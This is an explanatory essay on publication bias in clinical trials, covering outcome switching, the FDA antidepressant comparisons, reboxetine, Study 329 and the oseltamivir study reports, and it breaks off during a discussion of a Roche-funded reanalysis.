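# Publication bias in clinical trials, the remedies medicine adopted, and which of them AI safety research needs

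## How trial results go missing between the experiment and the reader

Publication bias is the tendency for a study to be published, or published sooner, because of what it found. In medicine it mostly concerns clinical trials, and a trial is usually more likely to appear in a journal if the new drug does better than its comparison. Doctors and the committees that write treatment guidelines depend on those journals. When disappointing trials go unpublished, these readers overrate the drug or miss a harm that somebody has already observed. Dickersin and Chalmers (2011), in *Recognizing, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*, call under-reporting scientific misconduct and write that patients have suffered and died unnecessarily because of it.

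The suspicion that null results were going unpublished took shape in psychology. In 1959 T. D. Sterling pointed out that the field's journals printed almost nothing but statistically significant findings, and *Publication Decisions Revisited* (Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam, 1995) still found a preference for such findings in a review of 11 major journals. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) supplied the lasting image by describing an extreme possibility, in which the journals hold the 5% of studies that are false positives while the other 95% lie in laboratory file drawers. Rosenthal did not claim that any field was in that state. Because nobody could tell how many studies had gone unreported, he proposed a way to calculate how many hidden null results would overturn a published conclusion.

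### What a trial measures

In an invented trial of a drug for knee pain, the investigators randomly assign 100 patients to take the drug and 100 to take a placebo. Because the two groups in a randomised trial like this one differ only by chance and treatment, a large enough difference between them at the end is evidence that the treatment caused it. After twelve weeks, the patients rate their pain from 0 to 100. The investigators have chosen this rating in advance as the primary outcome, the single measure by which they will judge the trial. They also record secondary outcomes, such as stiffness, walking speed, pain at four weeks and side effects.

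Suppose the drug truly lowers pain by 4 points, and patients' scores have a standard deviation (their typical spread around the average) of 20 points. Dividing 4 by 20 gives a standardised difference of 0.20, which is small by convention. This standardised difference is an effect size, a measure of how large the difference is that can be compared across trials using different pain questionnaires.

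Any one trial's estimate will fall above or below 0.20 by chance. With 100 patients in each arm, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is about 0.14, the square root of 1/100 + 1/100. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than one time in twenty if the drug did nothing. In this example, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.28, to be significant. A trial that estimated the effect at exactly its true value of 0.20 would therefore count as non-significant.

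One trial of this size settles little, so reviewers combine trials. A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies of the same question, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Averaging reduces the influence of luck, but it does not correct for trials the reviewers never see.

### From protocol to guideline

The knee-pain trial begins as a protocol, the written plan that fixes the outcomes, the number of patients and the analysis. A research ethics committee approves it before any patient joins. The researchers then recruit and follow the patients, analyse the results and write a manuscript, which a journal publishes after peer review. Later, systematic reviewers search for the paper and average its result with those of other trials in a meta-analysis, which a guideline panel uses to write its advice.

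Results go missing most simply when nobody writes up the trial. *Barriers towards the publication of academic drug trials* traces 139 trials that the Danish Medicines Agency had approved. Investigators started 128 of them, completed 119 and published 84. Of the 30 completed trials known to be unpublished, 16 had been reported in another form, such as a conference presentation, which a guideline panel may easily overlook. Schmucker, Schell and colleagues (2014), in *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees*, pooled 17 projects that had followed studies of many kinds after ethical approval. About 46% of the studies appeared as journal articles, although the share ranged from roughly a quarter to three quarters between projects.

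A missing trial wastes its patients' effort whatever the reason, but it misleads readers only if the reason is related to the result. Such a relationship is called publication bias. In the four projects that allowed the comparison, Schmucker and colleagues found that the odds of publication were 2.8 times as high for studies with significant results as for the rest (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.5). The bias is not always worst among randomised trials. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, reviewed 20 such cohorts, and in one from Oxford the bias was clear among observational and laboratory studies but not among randomised trials. In an Australian hospital cohort, however, the bias was stronger among clinical trials than among its studies as a whole. Two of the 20 cohorts were never published, including one that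 had found only limited evidence of publication bias.

A journal may reject the manuscript, or the paper may come out late. In a cohort of American HIV trials that Dwan and colleagues describe, investigators with positive results submitted their papers a median of 1.0 years after completing the trial, while those with negative results took 1.6 years. Publication then took another 0.8 years for positive results and 1.1 years for negative ones. The Australian cohort had a much wider gap, 4.8 years against 8.0, while a smaller Canadian one found no difference. Where negative results are delayed, a meta-analysis done soon after a drug appears will draw on an unusually favourable sample, even if every trial is eventually published.

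Publication does not end the risk. Suppose that the knee-pain trial shows no clear difference in pain at twelve weeks but a significant one in stiffness. The investigators might report the stiffness result and say nothing about walking speed or pain at four weeks. This is outcome reporting bias: reporting some of a study's measured outcomes and leaving out others because of their results. If they go on to present stiffness as the trial's main outcome, they have engaged in outcome switching, which means replacing the outcome named in advance as the main one with another after the data are known. Each additional outcome gives luck another chance. With five independent outcomes and a useless drug, the probability that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. (Outcomes in the same patients tend to move together, which lowers the figure somewhat.)

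Readers can detect a changed outcome only by comparing the paper with the trial's protocol. Dwan and colleagues describe two cohorts of trials in which researchers made this comparison in detail. Investigators had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome in 51 of 82 Danish trials and in 19 of 48 government-funded Canadian trials, and none of the Canadian papers mentioned an amendment to the protocol. Across the studies that checked, the odds of full reporting were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for statistically significant outcomes as for non-significant ones. Investigators can have legitimate reasons to change an outcome, but those reasons would not explain this difference. In the typical Canadian trial, 59% of harm outcomes were incompletely reported, compared with 31% of efficacy outcomes.

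A paper can also report the right outcome but make it sound better than it was. Suppose pain fell by 15 points on the drug and by 13 on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. The abstract might state that patients on the drug "improved significantly", which is true of the change since the start of the trial but isn't evidence that the drug works. Researchers call this spin. Some antidepressant trials that regulators had judged negative or questionable were published as apparent successes.

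### Forty trials of the same drug

The effect of selective publication on a meta-analysis can be calculated exactly. If forty teams each ran the knee-pain trial, with 100 patients per arm and a true effect of 0.20, their estimates would form a bell curve around 0.20 whose standard deviation is the standard error, 0.141. A reviewer who averaged all forty would expect an average close to 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.24.

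Suppose that only trials showing a significant benefit are published. An estimate must then exceed 1.96 × 0.141 = 0.277, which is 0.077, or about 0.55 standard errors, above the true effect. About 29% of values in a normal distribution lie more than 0.55 standard deviations above the mean, so about 12 of the 40 trials are published and 28 are not.

The average of the 12 follows from a standard formula for the mean of the part of a bell curve above a cut-off. To find how many standard deviations that mean lies above the centre of the whole curve, divide the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off by the share of the curve above it. Here the height is 0.344 and the share is 0.293, which gives 1.17. Multiplying by the standard deviation of 0.141 gives 0.17, and adding the true effect of 0.20 gives 0.37.

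So the drug appears nearly twice as effective as it is, with a benefit of about 7 points on the pain scale instead of the real 4. Pooling makes matters worse in one respect, because a meta-analysis of the 12 papers has a confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.45, which looks precise but excludes the true effect. The 28 missing trials have an average estimate of about 0.13. No one in this example has falsified anything, and each paper, read alone, is accurate. If the drug did nothing, about one trial in forty would still have passed the threshold by chance, with an estimate of around 0.33, and it would have been the only one published.

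Real selection is less strict. In the cohort of HIV trials, 74% of positive trials and 41% of the others had appeared in a journal by the time the researchers counted. Applying those rates to the forty knee-pain trials leaves about 20 in print, 9 significant and 12 not (the figures are rounded), with an average effect of 0.23. Losing whole trials at these observed rates would therefore exaggerate the effect by about a sixth. Outcome switching and selective reporting within the published papers would exaggerate it further.

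### Who holds the results back

The cohort studies mostly suggest that results go missing before they reach a journal, rather than because journals prefer exciting results. Dwan and colleagues report that, where researchers could find out what had happened to unpublished studies, between 63% and 100% had never been submitted to a journal. In the Danish cohort, journals had rejected two of the 156 unpublished trials. The Danish figures are less certain than they look, because the researchers had only a literature search to rely on for 123 of the 274 trials counted. Investigators' reasons for not publishing included null, uninteresting or statistically non-significant results.

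Estimates of publication bias are smaller for studies that are already closer to publication. The meta-analysis *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* found odds ratios for publishing significant over non-significant results of 2.40 among studies followed from their start, 1.62 among studies already presented at meetings, and 1.15 among manuscripts already submitted to a journal. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no bias. The last figure comes from only two cohorts, and its confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.10, so a fair amount of editorial bias is still possible. A study of submissions to *JAMA*, a leading general medical journal, also found no significant preference for positive results, but Dwan and colleagues caution that such a journal is unlikely to represent the specialist journals in which most trials appear.

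Editors may contribute to publication bias even if they reject few papers, because authors may not submit results they expect editors to reject. For *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* (2025), Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers across all disciplines. Of these, 1,489 had obtained null results and thought them important to share, but had never tried. In this group, 69% were concerned that journals were unlikely to accept the results, 52% did not know where to send them, and a quarter said that their co-authors or research group would not want to share them. Among the 2,119 respondents who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results, 58% said that a journal had accepted their latest one and 37% said that it had been rejected.

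Those acceptance figures make the fear look exaggerated, though not baseless. They record only the final decision, which sometimes came after several journals had refused the paper, and Springer Nature did not ask how positive papers fare. The people who submitted may also have had stronger null results than those who did not. Even if the fear is exaggerated, a researcher who expects rejection and has a more promising study to write up will not submit the null result.

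In the older cohorts, commercially funded trials were often less likely to be published, although the comparisons were inconsistent. In the registry-based projects that Schmucker and colleagues pooled, government-funded studies had 2.2 times the odds of publication of industry-funded ones. The newest cohort shows the reverse. In *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025) followed 347 trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada had approved in 2016. After eight and a half years, 8.3% of the industry-sponsored trials had no public results, compared with 33.7% of the others. Much of the gap comes from public trial registries, where companies had posted results for 84.5% of their trials and other sponsors for 10.2%.

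The share of trials with available results has risen since the early cohorts, but the improvement has levelled off. Results were available for 59% of trials approved in 2000–2003. For trials approved in 2012, Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials*, found results for 87% after ten years. When compared at eight and a half years, the figure was 82% for the 2012 trials and 80% for the 2016 trials. Some trials remain unpublished for reasons that have little to do with unwelcome findings. Nearly a third of the 2016 trials stopped early, most often because too few patients joined, and trials that stopped early were much more likely to stay unpublished.

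Cohorts like these show how many papers are missing, but they rarely include the missing results beyond an investigator's statement of whether a finding was significant. They therefore cannot show how far the published record exaggerates a particular drug's benefit. Calculating this requires the unpublished numbers, which regulators often hold for drugs that have gone through approval.

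## Antidepressant trials: what the regulator saw and what the journals printed

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a nearly complete record of the early trials of drugs that companies apply to sell in the United States. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support its application, and each protocol must state the primary outcome and the method of analysis in advance. After the trial, the company submits the results of that analysis and the raw data, which the FDA's own statisticians reanalyse. A company therefore cannot drop a disappointing trial or swap its primary outcome for a more flattering one, as it can when publishing in a journal. The public can read the FDA's reviews of approved drugs, the newer ones on its website and the older ones through a freedom of information request.

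The record leaves out most trials that companies run after approval, and if the FDA rejects a drug, outsiders may have no review to read. But for the trials behind an approved drug, outsiders can directly compare what the company found with what doctors could read.

### Seventy-four trials of twelve drugs

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, made that comparison for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. Erick Turner had reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his co-author Robert Rosenthal had written about the file drawer problem three decades earlier. The team took every randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of short-term treatment for depression from the FDA reviews, keeping only the doses that the FDA later approved. This gave them 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

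They then looked for a paper on each trial. They searched databases and the reference lists of review articles, asked the manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline for replying. To match a paper to a trial, they compared the drug, the doses, the number of patients, any comparison drug, the duration and the name of the lead investigator. Few papers identified a primary outcome, so they used the first comparison of drug and placebo in the results, which is roughly what a hurried reader would take as the main finding.

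The FDA had judged each trial as positive or negative on its primary outcome. Turner and colleagues added a third category, "questionable", for trials with no significant result on the primary outcome but significant results on several secondary ones. They also put "failed" trials in this category, in which typically even an established drug did not beat placebo.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
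|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 (51%) to be positive. Trial size does not explain which ones went unpublished, since the median was 153 patients for published trials and 146 for unpublished ones.

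The 11 trials in the fourth column are cases of outcome switching. In each, the drug had not significantly beaten placebo on the primary outcome, which two of the papers reported as secondary and nine omitted. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that calling these papers positive is a matter of opinion. But even a reader who noticed the switch in all 11 would have counted 37 of the 51 published trials as positive, or 73%. The count of unpublished trials is probably a little too high, because Turner and colleagues excluded papers that reported several trials together.

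The selection also made the drugs look more effective. The average effect size was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.35) across all the FDA's data and 0.41 (0.36 to 0.45) in the journals, which is 32% higher. On the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials thus raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and selective reporting within the papers raised it to 0.41. The first increase, about a fifth, is close to the one-sixth exaggeration in the knee-pain example under realistic publication rates.

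| Drug | Effect size, FDA data | Effect size, journals | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefazodone | 0.26 | 0.44 | 69% |
| Sertraline | 0.26 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Mirtazapine | 0.35 | 0.57 | 61% |
| Bupropion, sustained release | 0.17 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Paroxetine | 0.42 | 0.59 | 40% |
| Duloxetine | 0.30 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Venlafaxine | 0.40 | 0.51 | 28% |
| Venlafaxine, extended release | 0.40 | 0.51 | 27% |
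| Citalopram | 0.24 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Escitalopram | 0.31 | 0.36 | 16% |
| Fluoxetine | 0.26 | 0.29 | 14% |
| Paroxetine, controlled release | 0.32 | 0.36 | 11% |

(The percentages come from unrounded effect sizes.) The two drugs at the bottom of the table had no unpublished trials, so their smaller inflation came entirely from how the papers reported the results. The inflation varied so much between drugs that doctors could not have corrected for it by lowering every drug's effect size by the same amount. Mirtazapine looked stronger than venlafaxine in the journals but slightly weaker in the FDA's data, although differences this small are uncertain.

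Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing papers or journals had rejected them. Their comparison also covered only the benefits of one class of drug. But because the unpublished results are known, statisticians have since used these trials to test methods for correcting publication bias.

### Whether reporting improved

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same main title, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. There were 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA had again judged half of them positive. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals in agreement with the FDA. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 appeared as negative, 6 did not appear at all, and 2 appeared as positive. The share of negative trials reported transparently had therefore risen to 47%, from 11% for the older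 drugs. (The 2022 count for the older drugs is 4 of 37, slightly different from the 3 of 36 in the original paper.)

All eight of the badly reported trials belonged to two drugs. Vilazodone had two positive trials, both published, and five negative ones, all unpublished. Desvenlafaxine had one unpublished negative trial and two more that its manufacturer combined in a single paper. That paper used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and so found a significant combined result. When Turner, Cipriani and colleagues pooled the same two trials by the original method, they found an effect size of 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. The paper reported the separate, non-significant results only from the fifth page of its results section onwards. For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, every trial was published in agreement with the FDA.

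This pattern makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a company tends to decide on publication for a drug's whole set of trials. The 15 negative trials are therefore more like four decisions than fifteen. The inflation of effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 (0.29 in the journals against 0.24 in the FDA's data), and the remaining inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

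Turner, Cipriani and colleagues think that new rules on registering trials and posting their results probably played a major role in improving the reporting of antidepressant trials. They add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved it anyway. In their list of trials, none of the six unpublished trials has a public registry number, compared with 22 of the 24 published ones. That fits with registration making a trial harder to leave unpublished, although the unregistered trials may simply be older.

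### Reboxetine

Turner's method works only where a regulator's review is public. For reboxetine, an antidepressant approved in Germany and the United Kingdom in 1997, researchers had to get the missing trials from the manufacturer. In *Finding studies on reboxetine*, Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser (2010) describe the search from the perspective of Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), where they worked. This independent foundation assesses treatments for the committee that decides what the country's statutory health insurance covers.

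IQWiG asked Pfizer, which had acquired reboxetine along with its original makers, to sign an agreement. Pfizer would list every reboxetine trial it had sponsored, published or not. For the trials IQWiG selected, it would supply full documents, generally the clinical study reports (the detailed accounts that companies write for regulators). It would also let IQWiG publish the results. The complete list mattered most, because a company that chooses which unpublished trials to hand over can introduce further bias while appearing to correct publication bias.

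Pfizer did not provide the list, despite several requests. IQWiG could tell from review articles that more trials existed. By its preliminary report in June 2009, it knew of at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients, but could not obtain the data on almost two thirds of them. It declined to assess the drug because it judged that any answer from the available trials would be biased. After the preliminary report came out, Pfizer released most of the missing data. IQWiG's *Antidepressants* (2009), which announced the final report that November, attributes the change to public pressure. Using 17 trials, the institute found no proof that reboxetine helped, apart from indications of benefit in two specific situations, and it found proof of harm.

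*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) then measured how misleading the published trials were. It analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients that compared reboxetine with placebo, with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs, the most commonly prescribed antidepressants), or with both. Data on 74% of the patients, and on 86% of those in the comparison with placebo, had never been published.

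The trials measured depression on the Hamilton scale and counted patients as in remission if their final score was below a fixed threshold. In the published trials, reboxetine was significantly better than placebo and not significantly different from SSRIs. With all the data, its odds ratio for remission against placebo was 1.17 (0.91 to 1.51), where 1 means no difference, so the advantage was no longer significant. Against SSRIs the odds ratio was 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96), which means that patients on reboxetine were significantly less likely to reach remission.

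Eyding and colleagues calculated that the published data had overstated the benefit by 99 to 115% against placebo and by 19 to 23% against SSRIs. Working backwards from the complete results, the published trials alone must have given an odds ratio of roughly 2.5 against placebo, and one just below 1 against SSRIs. (These percentages describe odds ratios, so they are not comparable with the 32% that Turner and colleagues found for effect sizes.)

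The published trials also understated reboxetine's harms. They showed no significant difference from placebo in side effects, or in the number of patients who stopped treatment because of them. In the full data, the odds of each were more than twice as high on reboxetine as on placebo. The guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which relied on published studies, had already described reboxetine as better than placebo and as effective as other antidepressants.

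Pfizer defended reboxetine as an effective option. According to PharmaTimes' *IQWiG analysis slams Pfizer’s antidepressant reboxetine*, a spokesperson said the company disclosed its trial results to regulators around the world. But giving results to a regulator does not make them available to doctors or guideline panels. The German regulator also had not seen everything that IQWiG eventually saw, because some of the trials finished after the regulator had approved the drug.

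The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, made a more substantial objection in *Reboxetine* (2011), criticising Eyding and colleagues for leaving a positive trial out of their pooled estimate of response. That trial had 52 hospital patients and found an odds ratio of 11.4 in favour of reboxetine. Without it, the pooled odds ratio was 1.24 (0.98 to 1.56). The MHRA argued that an unusual result does not justify omitting a valid trial. When it included this trial and other early ones from the original licence application, it obtained an odds ratio of 1.47 (1.10 to 1.97), a significant benefit. It concluded that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks.

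The two sides disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Eyding and colleagues had decided in advance not to pool trials whose results differed too much, and they reported the hospital trial separately. They also found evidence that reboxetine worked better in hospital patients than in outpatients. In the two trials they identified as purely outpatient, the odds ratio for response was 1.05. The MHRA thought that care setting and severity of illness most likely explained the conflicting results. So reboxetine may well help some severely ill patients while doing little for the larger group with milder depression. Even the MHRA's estimate is well below what the published trials implied, and the MHRA had not published the meta-analysis behind it.

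Having all the trials did not settle the comparison with SSRIs either. An earlier meta-analysis by Papakostas and colleagues had included the same unpublished SSRI trials and found no significant difference in response. Eyding and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy because the earlier paper gave only its final estimates, not how many patients had responded. Phil Cowen, an Oxford psychopharmacologist, pointed out this disagreement to the Science Media Centre and supported the call for companies to release all their trial data.

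### Study 329

Study 329 is the best-known antidepressant trial to have changed its outcomes. It is not among Turner's 74 trials, which enrolled adults. The company that became GlaxoSmithKline compared paroxetine with placebo and an older drug, imipramine, in 275 adolescents with major depression over eight weeks. The protocol named two primary outcomes, the change in Hamilton score and the proportion of patients who responded. Paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on either. *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (Keller and colleagues, 2001) emphasized other measures on which the drug had done better, including some that the protocol had not specified, and concluded that it was generally well tolerated and effective for adolescents.

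*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalysed the trial from the company's own records, following the original protocol. Hamilton scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, which was not a significant difference. The reanalysis changed the account of harms more than that of benefit. The 2001 paper had counted suicidal thoughts and gestures as "emotional lability", a label few readers would have recognised as a warning. Individual patients' records showed more suicidal and self-injuring behaviour on paroxetine than the paper had reported. Classifying old case notes takes judgement, and a trial this small cannot estimate a rare harm precisely. The finding on benefit does not need such judgement, because it follows from the analysis the investigators had originally planned.

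### Whether the remaining benefit matters

Despite these cases, every one of the 12 drugs beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data for each. Only 51% of the trials were positive by the FDA's judgment, but that is about what one would expect from a real, modest effect. A typical trial had about 150 patients. If they were split evenly between drug and placebo, an estimate would have to reach about 0.32 to be significant, by the same calculation as in the knee-pain example. With a true effect of 0.31, roughly half of such trials would fall short by chance alone, though trials with several dose groups complicate this calculation.

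Within weeks of Turner's paper, a separate dispute broke out over whether so modest an effect is worth having. In *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, Kirsch and colleagues (2008) also used trials submitted to the FDA, for four of the same 12 drugs. They saw little reason to prescribe antidepressants to "any but the most severely depressed patients". Turner and Rosenthal (2008) pointed out in their reply, *Efficacy of antidepressants*, that the two teams had found almost the same effect size, 0.32 and 0.31, and had interpreted it in opposite ways.

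Kirsch and colleagues found that patients on the drugs improved by 1.8 points more on the Hamilton scale than patients on placebo. NICE had suggested that a difference of less than 3 points was too small to matter clinically. The difference reached 3 points only among the most severely depressed patients, mainly because they improved less on placebo. On this view, most patients would improve nearly as much without the drug and avoid its side effects. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree et al., 2014), which Kirsch co-wrote, later described the benefits found in such analyses as modest. It also noted that the earlier evidence came only from trials submitted for a drug's first approval. GlaxoSmithKline has since had to post the results of all its trials, so the 2014 analysis could use a fuller set for paroxetine.

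The case against the threshold is that 3 points is a convention, and that a small average difference can look larger when expressed as the share of patients who respond. Suppose 40% of patients respond on placebo and the drug shifts everyone's improvement by 0.31 standard deviations. About 52% would then respond on the drug, or one extra patient for every eight treated. Many accepted treatments help a smaller proportion. The journals' figure of 0.41 would give one extra patient for every six treated, so on this measure publication bias exaggerated the benefit but did not create it.

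Kirsch's supporters can answer that this calculation makes the drug look better than it is. Many of the extra "responders" might be patients whom the drug moved from just short of the cut-off to just past it, a change in symptoms too slight to notice. Alternatively, the drug might help a minority of patients a great deal and the rest not at all, in which case the average understates its benefit to those it helps. The average difference between the drug and placebo groups is the same in both cases, so publishing every trial's summary results would not show which is closer to the truth.

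## Oseltamivir: reviewing the full trial reports instead of the papers

Governments bought large stocks of the influenza drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, in case of a pandemic. The stronger argument for stockpiling was that the drug prevented complications such as pneumonia and kept people out of hospital. Healthy adults usually recover from flu within about a week, and recovering slightly sooner would hardly justify a national stockpile. Much of the evidence on complications and hospitalizations came from *Impact of Oseltamivir Treatment on Influenza-Related Lower Respiratory Tract Complications and Hospitalizations* (Kaiser and colleagues, 2003), a Roche-supported analysis that pooled ten company trials. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 9 of 1,350 on oseltamivir (0.7%) went into hospital, compared with 18 of 1,063 on placebo (1.7%).

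Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, relied on this analysis in its 2006 review. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out in a comment that most of the ten trials were unpublished. Only two had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, so Cochrane's reviewers had repeated the analysis's result without being able to check the data behind it.

By then, according to the BMJ (2014), England had spent more than £500m on a stockpile that also included zanamivir (Relenza), a similar drug from GlaxoSmithKline. The United States had spent more than $1.3bn on antiviral reserves, according to Cochrane.

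### Four years of requests

Tom Jefferson and his Cochrane colleagues asked Roche for the data they needed to reproduce Kaiser's analysis. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the company first declined and then sent only selected files. The reviewers concluded that their earlier evidence on complications "may be unreliable". After the BMJ and Channel 4 News reported the dispute, Roche agreed to give password-protected access to the full study reports, but then refused the team's requests for about three years.

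The full trial reports are called clinical study reports, and regulators and manufacturers agreed on a standard outline for them in 1995. The core of each report is arranged like a journal article but is much longer. The appendices contain the protocol and any amendments, the statistical analysis plan, the randomisation list, blank copies of the forms for recording patients' data, and certificates describing the drug and placebo. The oseltamivir reports averaged about 1,300 pages. With a complete report, a reviewer can check whether the investigators changed an outcome, or follow one patient's illness through several tables.

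Germany's IQWiG, the institute that had pressed Pfizer for the reboxetine trials, measured how much more these reports contain than journal articles do. It looked for 12 items that a reviewer needs, such as the method of randomisation and the adverse events. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, the study reports had complete information on 90% of items and journal articles on 46%. The two sets of documents did not cover exactly the same trials, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

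The European Medicines Agency gave Jefferson's team what it held, but it had a complete report for only one of the requested trials. The team used the core reports for a 2012 update while the BMJ campaigned publicly for the release of the rest. GlaxoSmithKline released its zanamivir reports early in 2013. Roche changed its policy that April and had handed over its oseltamivir reports by September.

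By this time the reviewers no longer trusted the journal articles, because eight of the 13 oseltamivir trials in adults were still unpublished and they had found reporting bias in some of the published ones. They therefore based their new review on the study reports and on regulators' comments. The review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), drew on 107 reports with more than 160,000 pages. Its main analysis covered 46 trials, 20 of oseltamivir with 9,623 participants and 26 of zanamivir with 14,628. The team also put all 107 reports online for others to reanalyse.

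### What the trials had measured

The table gives the main results for adults who took oseltamivir as a treatment. The differences in the last five rows are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Difference from placebo (95% confidence interval) | Patients treated for one to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first relief of symptoms | 16.8 hours shorter (8.4 to 25.1) | – |
| Hospital admission | 0.15, not significant (−0.78 to 0.91) | – |
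| Pneumonia, unverified | 1.00 lower (0.22 to 1.49) | 100 |
| Diarrhoea | 2.33 lower (0.14 to 3.81) | 43 |
| Nausea | 3.66 higher (0.90 to 7.39) | 28 |
| Vomiting | 4.56 higher (2.39 to 7.58) | 22 |

With oseltamivir, adults' symptoms began to ease after 6.3 days instead of 7. Symptoms began to ease 29 hours sooner in otherwise healthy children, but children with asthma showed no benefit. When people took the drug to prevent influenza, about 3 fewer in every 100 developed influenza symptoms.

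The result for hospital admission is easy to misread as showing that oseltamivir has no effect. Its confidence interval extends nearly a percentage point in each direction, and fewer than 2% of Kaiser's placebo patients were admitted. The trials were therefore compatible with a large reduction in admissions, no change, or an increase. A statistician writing in the Science Media Centre's *Tamiflu and Relenza for treatment and prevention of influenza* similarly noted that a claim without good evidence may still be true.

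The apparent reduction in pneumonia depended on what patients told the investigators. No trial defined pneumonia, and none of the oseltamivir treatment trials reported the drug's effect on cases confirmed by X-ray. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the reduction was not significant. Patients who feel better sooner may be less likely to report a bad cough as pneumonia. Reading the full reports could not settle this, because the investigators had not collected the necessary measurements.

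The evidence on psychiatric effects was also weak. In the two main treatment trials, psychiatric events became more common as the dose rose (p = 0.038). In the prevention trials, there was one extra event for every 94 people taking the drug, but the confidence interval ran from 36 to 1,538. The Science Media Centre's statistician noted that the increase in the treatment trials came mainly from patients on a higher dose than usual. In the prevention trials, the increase was significant only if the reviewers counted events that occurred after people had stopped taking the drug. The statistician also criticised Jefferson and colleagues for calling the drug's benefits small without saying the same of its harms.

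### Whether the full reports changed the ratings

Reviewers normally rate each trial's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting have shifted the result. Jefferson's team first rated 14 oseltamivir trials from the core reports alone, then rated them again once it had the appendices. *Risk of bias in industry-funded oseltamivir trials* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) compares the two sets of ratings. The team had hoped to include ratings based on journal articles too, but had these for only three trials.

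| Rating | Core reports | Full reports, "unclear" not allowed | Full reports, "unclear" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 26 | 88 | 24 |
| Unclear | 42 | 0 | 64 |
| Low risk | 62 | 42 | 42 |

The middle column shows the published headline result, in which 34 of the 62 low-risk ratings became high. But the team had dropped the "unclear" rating for the full reports, arguing that documents of that length should not omit details, so any missing information counted as high risk. After a peer reviewer suggested keeping the category, the team repeated the analysis with it. Only 12 of the 62 low-risk ratings then became high, while 22 became unclear, and the total number of high ratings fell slightly. So reading the appendices mostly made the reviewers less sure that the trials were sound, but did not convince them that more of the trials were biased.

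Some of the gaps they found were serious. Only one of the ten reports covering these trials included a protocol dated before the first patient joined, so the reviewers could rarely confirm that the stated outcomes were the original ones. In a group of trials in elderly patients, one placebo patient's case history described a hospital admission that was missing from the table of admissions, while another placebo patient was listed in the table but had no admission in their case history. These errors matter because the whole argument concerns a few dozen admissions.

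Jefferson and colleagues suggest that Cochrane reviews based on journal articles may have underestimated bias. But *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea* reports that journal articles made well-run trials of the painkiller diclofenac look worse than they were, because the articles left out details of the methods that the study reports contained.

### Which patients to count

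Roche called the Cochrane analysis flawed the day after it appeared, and published a 69-page response in October 2014. *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson and colleagues, 2015) challenged the analysis in more detail, using individual patients' data from Roche's trials. A foundation that had received an unrestricted grant from Roche funded the work. Dobson and colleagues found that, among patients with confirmed influenza, the drug shortened symptoms by 25.2 hours, reduced hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6%, and reduced chest complications that needed antibiotics from 8.7% to 4.9%.

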